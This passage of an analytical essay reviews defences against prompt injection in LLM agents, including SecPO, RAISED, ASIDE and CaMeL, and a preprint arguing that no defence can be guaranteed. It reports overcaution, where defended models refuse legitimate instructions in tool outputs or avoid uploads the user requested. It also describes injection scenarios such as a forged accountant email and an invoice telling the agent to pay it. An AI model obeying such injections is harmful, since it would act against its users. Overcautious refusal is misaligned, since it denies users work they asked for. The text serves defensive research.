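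StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO leave the decision about trust to the application. If the application marks the accountant's email as untrusted, the model should ignore the request for invoices. The attack success rate would be zero, but the owner's task would not get done. If the application marks the email as trusted, the model should follow everything in it, including a paragraph the accountant has quoted from someone else. The SecPO paper lists an email from someone you know as an example of trusted input. But a single label for the whole email is too coarse here, because the owner may want the model to follow only one of its requests.

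Other defences have to work out which instructions the user wants followed. Task Shield, for example, can recognise that sending the invoices serves the owner's request, but an instruction in the stranger's email may seem to serve it equally well. When a defence infers authority from text, an attacker who writes some of that text may be able to influence the result.

A model can also become too reluctant to follow instructions in data. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to change a password and finish the job without further help. The agent needs a verification code, which it can get with its tools. The undefended model retrieves the code and changes the password, while a model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that such training gives models many examples of instructions in tool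 outputs to reject but few to follow.

RAISED adds training examples in which the model must follow legitimate guidance from a tool. A frozen copy of the model generates these tasks, completes them, and writes injections for the tool outputs. Training then makes the defended model's next-token probabilities match those the frozen copy produces on clean data, whether or not the defended model's own input contains an injection. On AgentDojo, RAISED cut the attack success rate against Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised utility under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. Benign utility fell by 1 percentage point, compared with 7 points for SecAlign++, the training recipe behind Meta-SecAlign.

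These results suggest that a model can learn to follow some instructions in data and reject others. But the tests used only static attacks, and the model that wrote the training injections wasn't given the user's request. The defended model was therefore trained on few attacks tailored to that request, such as the stranger's imitation of the accountant.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives a simpler example of an injection that fits the user's topic. A user asks an agent to summarize an unpaid invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction for the agent to pay it. A detector that reads only the invoice must distinguish this instruction from the payment terms that invoices normally contain. A filter that also receives the user's request can reject the payment, because the user asked only for a summary.

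The best reply is therefore to give the defence more context. An application could supply the accountant's known address and the result of the mail system's check on the sender, which would often expose the stranger. This wouldn't settle what the owner meant if the real accountant asked for a bank transfer, but an agent can ask the owner, as a human assistant with the same doubt could. The argument rules out perfect accuracy for defences that lack the relevant facts, but the developer and the user can each supply some of those facts.

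### What failed attacks cannot prove

A trained model may not always respond correctly, even when it has the right context and correct labels. Developers can train and test it on only a finite number of inputs, while attackers can word a request in almost unlimited ways. Nothing in an ordinary language model's design forces it to treat an untested wording like a tested one, so an attack might succeed even after many others have failed. The same is true of filters that are trained or prompted models.

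*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, tries to prove this argument formally. It defines a property called semantic-faithful control, under which decisions such as whether to call a tool may depend on the meaning of untrusted text but not on how the attacker encodes it. It concludes that a defence cannot guarantee this property if the defence works entirely inside a model that processes instructions and data together.

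The proof doesn't establish the abstract's stronger claim that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such models. It shows only that correct behaviour on a finite set of inputs doesn't logically imply correct behaviour on the rest, not that every model fails on some input. Semantic-faithful control also differs from resisting injections, since an assistant that obeyed every stranger, whatever the wording, would have that property.

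Another part of the preprint asks how accurately anyone could identify the source of a text from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. A distance of 0.9 would mean an error rate of at least 5%. Overlap is certain for the vectors of single tokens, because a word such as "the" starts with the same vector in an instruction as in an email. For later layers, where the model has combined each token with its context, the preprint assumes overlap. Its measurements on Llama 3.1 8B compare the two distributions but don't prove that they overlap.

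Ye and colleagues provide more direct evidence about how models represent the source of a text. They distinguish two ways a model might resist an injection: identifying the text as coming from a tool, which would help against any wording, and recognising a familiar attack, which would fail against an unfamiliar one.

One experiment tested how much the markers matter by putting users' words from 200 real conversations inside markers for tool output. Role classifiers applied to the activations of four models gave the words an average probability of 76% to 88% of coming from the user, depending on the model, and never more than 20% of coming from a tool. The later a passage came in the input, the less its representation resembled that of a system prompt, and adding genuine system markers didn't change this.

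Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising attacks. Memorisation would also make defended models less useful, because a model that has learned to avoid file uploads in general may also avoid one that its user requests.

The experiments by Ye and colleagues support the claim that style can outweigh markers, but the conclusion about memorisation is less certain. They tested only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their classifiers could detect only information that a weighted sum of activations reveals, and a model might represent the source of a text in another form. SecPO's training on text also helped against instructions in images, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised wordings. Ye and colleagues suggest using their classifiers to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles, and it would be useful to test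 SecPO this way.

A different architecture could make the source of a text harder to forge. ASIDE, a method the preprint describes, gives instruction tokens and data tokens different vectors from the first layer onwards, so an attacker can't fake the difference by typing a marker. The preprint treats this method as exempt from its theorem, which seems too generous, because the model still has to learn what to do with the difference from a finite number of examples.

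The main reply to this argument is that a defence can be worth having even if it isn't guaranteed to work. The preprint itself compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which data overwrites part of a computer's memory and the machine runs that data as code. Engineers added protections against these attacks over about three decades. Attackers found ways around many of them, but the combination made attacks much harder.

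SecPO's results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If an attacker spends C on each target and succeeds against a share s of them, the attack breaks even when a successful theft is worth C/s. In Chen and colleagues' AgentDojo test, the genetic search succeeded about nine times as often against Meta-SecAlign as against SecPO. At the same cost per target, a stolen document would have to be worth about nine times as much for an attack on SecPO to break even. The true factor is probably higher, because a search can stop once it succeeds, so attacks on the weaker model cost less. This could deter someone who steals ordinary documents in bulk, but not someone after a contract worth millions.

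Developers can also limit what a hijacked model can do. Dhouib and colleagues describe one such design, CaMeL, as fixing the program's sequence of steps from the user's request and enforcing rules on data outside the model. *ResumeShield* explains that such designs aim to contain the consequences of an injection instead of preventing it. Their protection therefore doesn't depend on the model resisting every attack.
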